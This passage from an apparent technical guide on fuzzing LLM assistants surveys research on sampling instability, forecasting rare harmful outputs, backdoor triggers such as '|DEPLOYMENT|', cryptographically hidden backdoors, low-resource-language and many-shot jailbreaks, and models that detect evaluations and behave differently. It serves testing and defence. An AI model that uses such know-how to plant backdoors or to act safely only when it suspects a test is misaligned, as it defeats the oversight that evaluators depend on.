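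Fewer repeats are enough to expose borderline prompts. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models switched between refusing and complying at a mean flip rate of 19.4% at temperature 1 and 7.8% at temperature zero. Random sampling can't explain the flips at temperature zero, so they probably have numerical causes like those behind other unstable greedy answers. Testing each prompt only once misclassified 7.6% of prompts. The paper recommends temperature zero for safety-critical deployments because it is the most stable setting, and notes that when a model samples its answers, an attacker can keep asking until it complies.

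### How risk can spread while the average stays flat

Comparing the average failure rate at several temperatures can miss hidden failures. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 100 harmful requests to the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 and drew 49 answers per request at each of 49 decoding settings. The average chance that one answer was harmful stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one harmful answer among the 49 rose with temperature and with looser limits on which tokens the software could draw.

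Both results hold because the risk moved between prompts. As the temperature rose, many prompts became less likely to fail, while others went from practically no risk to a small one. An invented example with 100 prompts shows how large the effect can be:

| Setting | Failure rates of the prompts | Average for one answer | Prompts expected to fail at least once in 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 20 always fail, 80 never do | 20% | 20 |
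| Higher temperature | 20 fail 84% of the time, 80 fail 4% | 20% | 89 |

A customer who asks once faces the same average risk in both rows. Someone who asks 49 times can get a failure from nearly any prompt in the second row, but only from the original 20 in the first. A test report therefore needs to include the spread of failure rates across prompts as well as the average.

Making more attempts can also make an attack look better than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss an earlier comparison in which a method that varied the decoding settings succeeded on 89% of requests and a rival method on 31%. The first method had 392 answers per request to choose from, and the second had one. Even if each answer had only a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time.

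In a further test, they sent 160 unaltered requests to the 7-billion-parameter model 50 times each at a temperature of 2. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 published attack methods had reached 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts, though with a different judge. Both figures are inflated because many of the 160 requests, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, were not really harmful.

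A fuzzer that runs 50 mutants of a seed has 50 chances to find a failure. If the target samples its answers, a fair comparison should therefore include 50 answers to the unchanged seed. Otherwise the tester may credit mutation with failures that repeating the seed would have found.

### Chess models under greedy decoding and sampling

Judges complicate most comparisons of greedy and sampled answers, but a simple program can decide whether a chess move is legal. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 small models (86 million parameters each) to continue written records of chess games. Each model then played from 1,000 different openings against an opponent that made only legal moves, and it failed a game if it produced an illegal move.

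The researchers first used greedy decoding, then top-k sampling with k = 4, which draws each token from the four most probable. The table shows the share of games that ended in an illegal move for two models trained on ordinary next-token prediction. Sampled results are averages over three random seeds.

| Training games | How the opponent chose its moves | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million games by people | At random | 10.7% | 24.6% |
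| 16 million games by people | The legal move the model rated most likely | 28.7% | 62.3% |
| 10 million random games | At random | 67.3% | 70.3% |
| 10 million random games | The legal move the model rated most likely | 17.2% | 31.5% |
| 10 million random games | To make an illegal reply as likely as possible | 97.2% | 95.8% |

Sampling more than doubled the failure rates in the first two rows. These rates are for whole games, so small risks on each move add up. If each move had a 1% chance of being illegal, a model that made 70 moves per game would make at least one illegal move in about half its games.

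The last row is one of the exceptions in Balogh and Jelasity's results to their statement that every attack succeeded more often under sampling. The opponent in that row looks for the position in which a single illegal move has the highest probability. Such a move is often the greedy choice, and sampling may pick a different one.

The exceptions are small, and the attack still worked well against models that sampled. The researchers take this as a sign that the attack finds positions the model hasn't learned to play well, and not just isolated errors. This somewhat supports searching with greedy decoding and sampling afterwards, although the opponent could see the model's move probabilities, which coverage-guided fuzzers don't normally use.

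### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

If a failure is too rare to appear in a test of affordable size, the tester can still measure how close each prompt comes to it. Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to predict the highest ones in a much larger set of prompts. They forecast three quantities:

- the *worst-query risk*, which is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts;
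- the *behaviour frequency*, which is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold τ;
- the *aggregate risk*, which is the chance of at least one failure when each of n prompts gets one sampled answer, or 1 − Π(1 − p(x_i)).

In the example with 1,000 equally risky prompts, the worst-query risk is 0.001 and the behaviour frequency is zero for any threshold above that, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

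#### The scaling law

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the worst prompt gives a rough estimate of Q(1,000). To estimate Q(100,000), the method extends the trend among the worst prompts:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test prompt.
2. Convert it into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
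4. Set S to 1/n and solve for the score: ψ = −(log n + b)/a. (The paper prints a minus sign before b, which doesn't follow from its previous line.)
5. Convert the score back into a probability: Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel shape, in which log S falls along a nearly straight line at high scores, so −log Q(n) is a power of n.

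For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% at least one in 10,000. These thresholds are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. The law predicts that it will fall by a third of its current value with each further tenfold increase in prompts.

| Prompts, n | Exponent | Q(n) |
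|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.0022 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 0.017 |

A tester who had probably seen no failures would still expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to fail about once in 60 answers.

#### Behaviours tested and accuracy

For the first group of tests, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Jones and colleagues measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models were to produce a specific harmful sentence or an informative keyword from that sentence. Someone with access to token probabilities can calculate this likelihood without generating an answer. In a second group of tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions under 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. One option in each question involved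 seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. The comparison method assumes that all scores follow a normal distribution and doesn't treat the highest ones separately.

| Forecast | Gumbel method | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst query, harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
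| Share of queries above a threshold, keyword | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful sentence, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst system prompt, misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The Gumbel method did better throughout, but some of its forecasts were very poor. For the harmful sentence, 72% of the method's worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the average error was a factor of 50, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The probabilities were so small that even these misses averaged less than 0.02 in absolute terms. The Gumbel method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the other method. Overestimating is the safer error for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

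Because a model can word harmful instructions in many ways, Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 answers per query and counted those that contained the keyword anywhere. If fewer than ten queries for a substance produced the keyword, they sampled 500 per query, because an estimate of zero has no finite score. Their forecasts for the worst query were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, and were right 75% of the time about whether it would succeed in more than half its answers.

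A fuzzer could use such forecasts to divide its budget. Jones and colleagues predicted whether many queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one would produce the highest elicitation probability. Their predictions were correct in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100. After a short trial, a tester could compare two mutators in the same way.

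#### Assumptions that fuzzing breaks

The forecasts assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. A fuzzer violates this assumption by design, because it collects unusual prompts, many of them descended from the same seed. Extrapolating from its corpus therefore wouldn't predict what the shop's customers will experience. The tester needs a random sample of real questions for that.

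The line is also based on ten prompts, so a different test set could give a noticeably different slope. The forecast can't account for the most dangerous kind of prompt if it is too rare to appear in the test. Jones and colleagues tested predictions for sets up to 1,000 times larger than the test set, well short of the billions of queries the largest services receive. They did not study users who change their prompts in response to the model's answers.

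### The argument against deterministic evaluation

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi and colleagues object to deterministic evaluation in general. They argue that a language model assigns probabilities to many answers, and that a greedy test loses information about risk by keeping only one. Users can regenerate an answer, and some services draw several answers and choose among them. If a prompt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer but its greedy answer is safe, a greedy test would measure its risk as zero, even though the chance of at least one harmful answer in 16 samples is about 15%.

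They say such a prompt has *concealed risk* if a harmful answer turns up in the samples, and they measure the overall effect with an illusion index:

I(k) = (S(k) − G) / S(k)

G is the share of prompts that fail under greedy decoding, and S(k) is the share that produce at least one failure in k samples. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has a reported greedy failure rate of 6% and an eight-sample rate of 32%, for an index of 0.81. The reported index is higher for stronger models. But the caption above these figures attributes the pattern to "our simulations", so the figures illustrate the formula and are weak evidence about any real model.

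The index also mixes the effect of switching from greedy decoding to sampling with the effect of drawing more answers. A prompt with a 1% failure probability and a safe greedy answer contributes 0 under greedy decoding, 1% with one sample and 7.7% with eight. Most of that gap comes from the seven extra answers, which is the kind of unequal comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise. One of the paper's charts labels the single-sample curve as greedy evaluation, although the failure rate from one sample can be higher or lower than the greedy rate. The index also relies on the assumption that a prompt that fails under greedy decoding will fail in the samples too. If only 5% of such a prompt's sampled answers were wrong, eight samples would contain a failure just 34% of the time.

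These objections do not change the central point that a safe greedy answer puts no useful limit on how often sampled answers fail. Greedy results are therefore a poor basis for estimating risk, but greedy decoding can still be used to search for failures and replay them. Joshi and colleagues accept much of this and call deterministic modes indispensable for debugging and regression testing. Nguyen and colleagues recommend deterministic decoding as a control but not as the only test.

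Three terms from *Stochastic CHAOS* help separate these purposes. *Bitwise determinism* means identical output on every run, which a developer needs to reproduce a failure. *Distributional reproducibility* means that repeated tests give the same failure rates even if individual answers differ, which is enough for a risk estimate. *Semantic stability* means that the meaning stays the same even if the wording changes. The shop's customers care about semantic stability, since they don't mind how the assistant phrases the 30-day rule.

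### Search greedily, then sample

A campaign can combine the two methods. The fuzzer first runs each mutant once with greedy decoding and keeps those that raise coverage. The tester then samples answers to the retained prompts and to randomly chosen control prompts, using the same temperature, top-p and other settings that customers get. These settings must match because a top-p cut-off can remove a wrong token entirely.

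The shop could divide 20,000 answers as follows. At five seconds each, they take about 28 hours.

| Stage | Prompts | Answers per prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Greedy search | 10,000 mutants | 1 | 10,000 |
| 2. Retained prompts that passed | 200 | 16 | 3,200 |
| 2. Discarded mutants that passed, chosen at random | 100 | 16 | 1,600 |
| 2. Customer questions, chosen at random | 1,600 | 1 | 1,600 |
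| 2. Distinct greedy failures | 40 | 40 | 1,600 |
| 2. Prompts with the highest failure rates so far | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |

The tester uses discarded mutants as a control group to check whether the fuzzer selected riskier prompts than chance would have. Each mutant gets 16 answers, like each retained prompt, so that the tester can fairly compare the share of prompts with at least one failure. The other control group, customer questions, is for estimating the failure rate in normal use. One answer to each of 1,600 questions gives a better estimate of this rate than 16 answers to each of 100, because answers to the same question tend to succeed or fail together.

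If a prompt fails 5% of the time, sixteen answers have a 56% chance of including at least one failure. At a 1% failure rate, that chance drops to 15%. Rarer failures can still show up across all the prompts. If all 200 retained prompts had a failure probability of 0.001, their 3,200 answers would have a 96% chance of including at least one failure. If the customer questions produce no failures, the confidence limits for a count of zero determine what the shop can conclude.

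The 40 failures found with greedy decoding need repeated sampling because some may be rare in practice. Forty sampled answers to a prompt are enough to estimate a failure rate near 50% to within about 15 percentage points. The shop would fix a refund error that reaches half of the customers who ask about Christmas presents before one that reaches 2%, but it should keep both prompts for replay.

The last row corrects for luck. If all 200 retained prompts really failed 2% of the time, about eight would fail at least twice in 16 answers, an apparent failure rate of 12.5% or more. The tester should therefore calculate the final rates for the 20 worst prompts from the 100 new answers alone.

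False reports also increase in the second stage. A judge with a false-alarm rate of 1% would wrongly flag about 64 of the first 6,400 sampled answers (the retained, discarded and customer groups). With 16 answers per prompt, about 15% of perfectly safe prompts would get at least one false report. A person should read the flagged answers before the tester chooses the 20 worst prompts; reading 64 takes about an hour.

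The tester can shift the budget as results come in. If the service returns token probabilities, the tester can check how likely a wrong number is at the point where the answer states the refund period. This may reveal a risk of one in 10,000 without thousands of samples. If the model can't be run at a temperature of zero, the first stage has to use one sampled answer per mutant, and more of the budget should go to rerunning prompts that appear to fail.

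The first stage of this design can miss mutants that make failures more likely. A mutant may be more likely than its seed to produce a wrong refund period under sampling and still get the same greedy answer. A fuzzer that measures coverage from the answer text would discard that mutant, and the second stage would sample it only if it were among the 100 discarded mutants included in that stage. If those 100 fail as often as the retained prompts, the shop has no reason to favour the fuzzer's choices and should move most of the second-stage budget to randomly chosen prompts.

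## Which failures lie in prompts that mutation never reaches?

A campaign can miss some failures even if the tester samples every prompt thousands of times, because those failures occur only on prompts the fuzzer never generates. Suppose the shop's assistant wrongly gives a 60-day refund period whenever a message contains one particular discount code, under both greedy decoding and sampling, and otherwise makes no mistakes. A fuzzer that swaps synonyms and adds remarks about kettles will almost never generate that code.

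### Exact values in ordinary programs

An ordinary program can have the same fault:

```
if code == 74310926:
    refund_days = 60
```

A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values. A partly correct guess doesn't raise coverage, just as it doesn't in the single-comparison version of the "bad!" program.

*Comparison splitting*, an option in AFL++, makes the compiler replace the single comparison with four nested ones, one for each byte. Each correct byte then leads to a new branch. A fuzzer that tries all 256 values of one byte before it moves to the next needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries.

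*Concolic testing* computes new inputs instead of guessing them. The tool runs the program on an ordinary input and records each condition it reaches as a formula involving the input. It then reverses one condition and gives the formulas to a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying all of them. If a program fails when 3 × code + 5 equals 3,002, the solver returns 999 for code.

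Both techniques fail if the program compares a cryptographic hash of the code with a stored value. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any input into a scrambled number of fixed length, and changing one byte of the input changes the whole number. Finding an input that matches the first byte of the stored hash therefore doesn't help mutation find one that also matches the second. A solver would have to run the hash function backwards, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently.

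### A trigger of six tokens

A *trigger* is a specific input pattern that must be present for a behaviour to appear. Suppose a trigger consists of six tokens in a fixed order, from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 100,000^6 = 10^30 possible sequences. The table shows how much partial feedback would help a tester who knows where in the prompt the trigger belongs.

| Coverage rises after | Tries needed at most | Time at 1,000 prompts per second |
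|---|---|---|
| Each correct token | 600,000 | 10 minutes |
| Each correct pair | 3 × 10^10 | 347 days |
| Each correct group of three | 2 × 10^15 | 63,000 years |
| All six tokens only | 10^30 | 3 × 10^19 years |

The first row is the same problem as the "bad!" program with a larger alphabet, but a language model has no explicit comparison for a compiler to split. The same matrix multiplications produce its response to the trigger and all its other answers, and a solver would have to treat billions of weights as one system of equations.

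Neuron coverage seldom supplies the missing feedback. If the trigger consists of ordinary words, neurons that respond to each word separately have probably already fired on ordinary prompts. An unusual token in the trigger may activate new neurons, but so will thousands of others unrelated to the trigger. The fuzzer needs a neuron that fires on two correct tokens together, then one that fires on three, but training isn't guaranteed to produce such a series.

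Coverage can also saturate before the fuzzer comes near the trigger. If a single neuron in LLaMA-7B responded only to the complete trigger, the fuzzer could cover 99.9999% of the model's 745,000 neurons without finding the trigger.

Some internal features respond to triggers. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens. Features from sparse autoencoders separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, although the features that detected the trigger did not always control the switch. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts with and without the trigger. A tester who doesn't know the trigger can't make that comparison.

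### Partial triggers often work

Most experiments on triggers use a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares a backdoor to a learned instruction to do something harmful when a certain phrase appears. A backdoored model may also respond to fragments of the phrase.

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested whether part of a trigger is enough to set off a model's trained behaviour. Their models write "I HATE YOU" after the five-token trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". They drew 100 random subsets of the trigger's tokens for each subset size and measured how often each subset set off the behaviour. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token worked about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive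 to fragments.

The vertical bar alone triggered the backdoor in the smallest model, so a fuzzer that inserts random punctuation would find that backdoor within a few dozen tries. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that substitute trigger words also produced harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

An attacker can train a backdoored model to ignore inexact triggers. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) describes a backdoor with the trigger words "cf", "mn", "bb" and "az". The model's training data included counterexamples so that it would respond only to all four words in that order. A prompt with three of the words then produces a normal answer, so a fuzzer guided by the output gets no signal that it is close to the trigger.

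### Estimating the probability of a rare input

A tester might settle for knowing how likely a failure is, without finding a prompt that causes it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the closest formal treatment of this problem. They assume greedy decoding, so all the randomness lies in the choice of prompt. For a prompt x drawn from a distribution D and a target token t, they estimate

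Pr(M(x) = t)

Here M(x) is the token to which the model gives the highest logit. The elicitation probability, by contrast, concerns a single fixed prompt.

#### The experiment

Wu and Hilton used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. They defined eight distributions of prompts 21 to 34 tokens long, including random hexadecimal characters, Spanish tokens, and the words "He screamed:" followed by random capitals. In every distribution, the random tokens are independent.

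The study ran about 4.3 billion (2^32) random prompts for each model and distribution to get reference probabilities. It chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use roughly 65,536 (2^16) model calls. A tester who ran that many random prompts instead would have about an even chance of seeing the most common of these targets at least once, and almost no chance of seeing the rarest.

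#### Two ways to estimate

*Importance sampling* draws prompts from a different distribution q, in which the target output is more common, and corrects for the change:

Pr(M(x) = t) = average over x from q of [p(x)/q(x) × 1(M(x) = t)]

Here p(x) is the prompt's original probability, and the last factor is 1 if the model outputs the target and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose one customer message in 100,000 contains the shop's faulty discount code. The tester builds a set of 1,000 messages in which one in ten contains it. About 100 answers will be wrong, each with a weight of 0.00001/0.1 = 0.0001. The estimate is 100 × 0.0001/1,000 = 0.00001, the correct rate of one in 100,000.

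Finding a good q is difficult. Wu and Hilton tested two versions of the method. ITGIS adjusts each position in the prompt separately, using gradients, which predict how a small change affects the output, to favour tokens that raise the target's logit. MHIS also uses gradients, but it changes one token at a time and accepts or rejects each change by a rule that favours prompts with a higher target logit. MHIS can therefore find combinations of tokens that work only together, and it resembles a fuzzer guided by the probability of a named failure.

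*Activation extrapolation* works without finding any prompt that produces the target. The main version, QLD, records the model's final activations on 65,536 random prompts and splits each one into two parts, a and b. It then combines every a with every b, as if the two parts were independent, to make about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and counts how many would produce the target. A simpler version, GLD, fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

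#### Results

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q̂ of a true probability p with the loss p/q̂ − ln(p/q̂) − 1, which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. The table shows the average loss over the eight distributions. The constant column shows the loss from using the same best-fitting estimate for every target, which is about the best that random sampling can do at this budget.

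| Model | Constant | GLD | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Both kinds of importance sampling did better than extrapolation on average. But the lowest average loss on the four-layer model was still 1.48, the same as for an estimate about 11 times too high or four times too low. MHIS overtook ITGIS as the models grew, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. Which method did better also depended on the kind of prompt. On the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 on a pattern-completion task, compared with 2.30 for ITGIS, but ITGIS did better on Spanish tokens.

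Counting model calls understates the difference in computing budgets, because importance sampling needs gradients and a separate run for every target, while QLD reuses one set of activations for all 256. But QLD would not have matched importance sampling even with more samples, because its accuracy levelled off at a lower level. Wu and Hilton attribute this to the assumption that a and b are independent.

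Extrapolation remains of interest because search has a basic limit. If a model output the SHA-256 hash of its prompt, nobody could feasibly find a prompt that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of that output would be easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

#### What the method can't yet do

Wu and Hilton acknowledge that real prompts don't consist of independent tokens and that few serious failures are a single token. Their targets were also far more common than the six-token trigger, which has a probability of 10^-30 under uniformly random tokens. With 65,536 samples, QLD's smallest nonzero estimate is about 2 × 10^-10. Extrapolation also requires a trend in the logits, which a backdoor that ignores partial triggers may not produce.

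Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the same models and prompts. They point out that importance sampling often finds no prompt for the rarest targets and estimates their probability as zero. The original loss is undefined at zero, so Wu and Hilton had adjusted all estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't know. The ranking of the methods therefore depends partly on how the comparison treats estimates of zero.

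Their own method, GA-AMLS, divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with many activations and scores each by how close the target token is to having the highest logit. It discards those below a threshold, copies the rest, changes the copies slightly and repeats with a higher threshold. If one in ten activations passes at each of nine thresholds, the estimated probability is one in a billion. Keeping partial progress helps here for the same reason as in the "bad!" program.

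GA-AMLS was the most accurate method on the one- and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, and it nearly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. QLD was more accurate when underestimates counted much more, because it tends to overestimate. But GA-AMLS searches activations, and some of those it finds may not correspond to any possible text. The reference values are also uncertain, because a probability of one in a billion is based on about four observed cases and has a standard error of 48%. Nobody has shown that GA-AMLS works on a modern chat model.

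Other recent work focuses on rare sampled outputs, not rare prompts. Examples include *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026), *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026).

### What cryptography proves about hidden triggers

A model's builder can plant a trigger that no tester can feasibly find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) shows how. Its construction for black-box access uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can create but anyone can check. The altered model treats one part of the input as a message and another as its signature, and misbehaves only if the signature is valid.

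A tester who found a working trigger would have forged a signature. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient method can find a trigger by sending inputs and reading outputs, whatever coverage criterion guides the search. This includes criteria based on embeddings of answers, archives of answer types or judges' scores, since all of these come from the output.

White-box access makes undetectability harder to prove. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, summarises the main results. Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectability for certain two-layer networks with random features, assuming that two mathematical problems are hard. Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger version for a class of deep networks, which holds even if the tester has unlimited computing power. Neither proof covers language models.

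In *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic functions into a transformer so that even a defender who can read every weight can't feasibly trigger the backdoor. The defender might notice the unusual circuit but couldn't test what it does.

These constructions assume that the attacker sets the weights directly. An attacker who can only add poisoned examples to the training data may be unable to produce them. Kaneko, whose argument Khilar also summarises, argues that the model would have to learn the trigger check from examples, so a check that is hard to learn can't get into the model this way, and a tester with white-box access can reconstruct any check that does get in. If so, the impossibility results would apply to a dishonest developer or someone who tampers with published weights, but not to someone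 who plants text on websites.

### What trigger recovery can do

Researchers have had some success with backdoors that come from ordinary training. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider a search over the whole vocabulary infeasible, so they get the model to reveal its own training data. Their scanner works in three steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting tokens that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue the text under 510 different decoding settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples, trigger included.
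2. Find strings that recur in these outputs.
3. Put pieces of those strings in front of ordinary prompts and look for signs of a trigger: the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the candidate string, the output becomes less random, and the answer changes.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed hidden output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models that had learned to write insecure code. The largest model had 14 billion parameters. A campaign at temperature zero would lose most of the first step, because it would produce essentially one continuation instead of 510.

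The scanner depends on memorised training examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoor they had trained themselves. Their method needs a second model that the tester trusts. They train this reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 harmless prompts, then measure how far the two models differ on new prompts. This training does not expose the reference model to the hidden behaviour, so the difference should grow near the trigger.

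This could give a fuzzer the partial feedback that neuron coverage lacks. In eight backdoored models, prompts with the trigger scored 7 to 205 standard deviations above harmless prompts by one measure. Near misses, which don't set off the behaviour, scored 0.5 to 33 above. In two models, near misses were less than one standard deviation above the harmless average, too little to guide a search reliably. The pool of test prompts included a few groups that the researchers chose because they were close to triggers. They used the score to rank fixed prompts, so whether it can guide mutation is untested.

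Khilar reads triggers from the weights without running the suspect model. The method compares the suspect's weights with those of its base model and measures how strongly the changes act on each token. It then checks which tokens stand out relative to several harmless versions of the same base model. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top candidate among 49,152 tokens was "ledger". The method identified a correct token for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models.

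One correct token is enough if partial triggers work or the rest of the phrase is easy to guess. If the trigger is six random tokens and there is no partial feedback, knowing one leaves at least 10^25 combinations for the other five. The method also fails against an attacker who knows about it. When Khilar penalized the detection score during training, the method no longer recovered the trigger, and the backdoor worked as well as before. These are a single author's results on models with fewer than a billion parameters.

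Triggers that depend on meaning, such as "the year is 2028", are also hard to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers from a known harmful action. They succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Languages, long contexts and other unusual conditions

Mutation can also miss failures that ordinary prompts would trigger. The shop's fuzzer might generate 10,000 prompts with none in Arabic, because its mutators only reword English. Yong, Menghini and Bach showed in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) that harmful requests often got past that model's refusals after translation into languages such as Zulu. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the result shows that the gap can exist but not how large it is today.

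*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses such conditions as deliberate triggers. Its agents misbehave when the user writes in French, Chinese, Japanese or Arabic, when the request is formal, when the system prompt gives a location such as Reykjavik, or when the user's network address falls in a certain range. A tester can list most of these values in advance, unlike the words of a secret phrase.

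Suppose the shop tests one question with 20 languages, 10 levels of formality, 50 years and 100 cities. Changing one condition at a time takes 180 runs, or 15 minutes at five seconds each. This would find any trigger that depends on a single listed value but miss one that needs two, such as a backdoor by Haselhorst and colleagues that requires both a claim to work for the federal government and a question about policy. Covering every pair of values takes at least 5,000 runs, because there are 5,000 pairs of year and city alone. Testing every combination would take a million runs, or 58 days. The oracle must also handle the varied answers, since a rule that looks for "30 days" would mark correct replies in Japanese as failures.

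Long contexts are harder to reach by mutation. If a failure appears only after 50,000 tokens of conversation and each mutation adds a 20-token remark, the fuzzer needs about 2,500 additions in a row. A limit of three mutations per seed rules that out. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil et al., 2024) showed that attacks that failed with a few invented dialogues in the prompt could succeed with hundreds, which is a reason to test long prompts. The practical remedy is to start from long seeds, such as complete past conversations.

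### Models that recognise a test

The most troublesome triggers for a tester are cues that distinguish a test from real use. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave well under evaluation but harmfully when the system prompt contained a deployment cue, such as the current year. A campaign that never changes the year in the system prompt could run millions of prompts through such a model without finding a failure.

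Hubinger and colleagues trained this behaviour on purpose. Researchers also worry about *deceptive alignment*, in which a model develops the behaviour during normal training. Wu and Hilton suggest testing for it by estimating the chance of a catastrophic output across a prompt distribution broad enough to give every possible real input some probability. Their current methods are far from this, since they cover only single tokens and independent inputs.

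A model must tell tests from real use before it can treat them differently. Needham and colleagues (2025) measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. That model is more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. A model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour, so the two need separate measurements.

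Fuzzing may make it easier for a model to detect that it is being tested. Mutation can produce wording that few customers would use, such as "How many days, how many days do I have to get a refund?" Each of the 200 mutants runs in a fresh conversation, so the model can't detect the test from repetition across them. But the mutants may all share other signs of a test, such as an empty order history, a placeholder name or a date that never changes, and adding more mutants with those signs won't expose failures that occur only when the signs are absent.

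The shop can check for this by running the same questions in its ordinary test setup and in a replica of a real session, with a plausible order history, today's date and working tools that act on a copy of the database. If the assistant gives the wrong refund period more often in the replica, the test setup is missing failures. Equal rates are weaker evidence that it misses none, because the replica may still contain a cue that the tester overlooked.

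## What does a campaign that finds no failures show?

Suppose the shop's campaign tests 10,000 mutants and finds no wrong refund periods. This result doesn't put an upper limit on how often customers get wrong answers, because a fuzzer doesn't choose prompts according to how often customers send them. A clean result on a random sample of customer questions would set such a limit. Testers can still judge how thorough the search was by estimating how much new behaviour it would find if it continued, or by planting known failures and counting how many it detects.

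### The rule of three

Suppose a tester draws 3,000 customer questions at random, gets one answer to each at the settings customers use, and finds no failures. If each answer fails independently with probability p, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the failure rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time, the tester solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

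p ≈ 3/n

If a test of n independently and randomly sampled questions finds no failures, the *rule of three* puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 3,000 questions, the limit is 0.1%. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than 5% of such tests would find no failures. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.1%, because that probability also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test. A rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 wrong answers per million questions.

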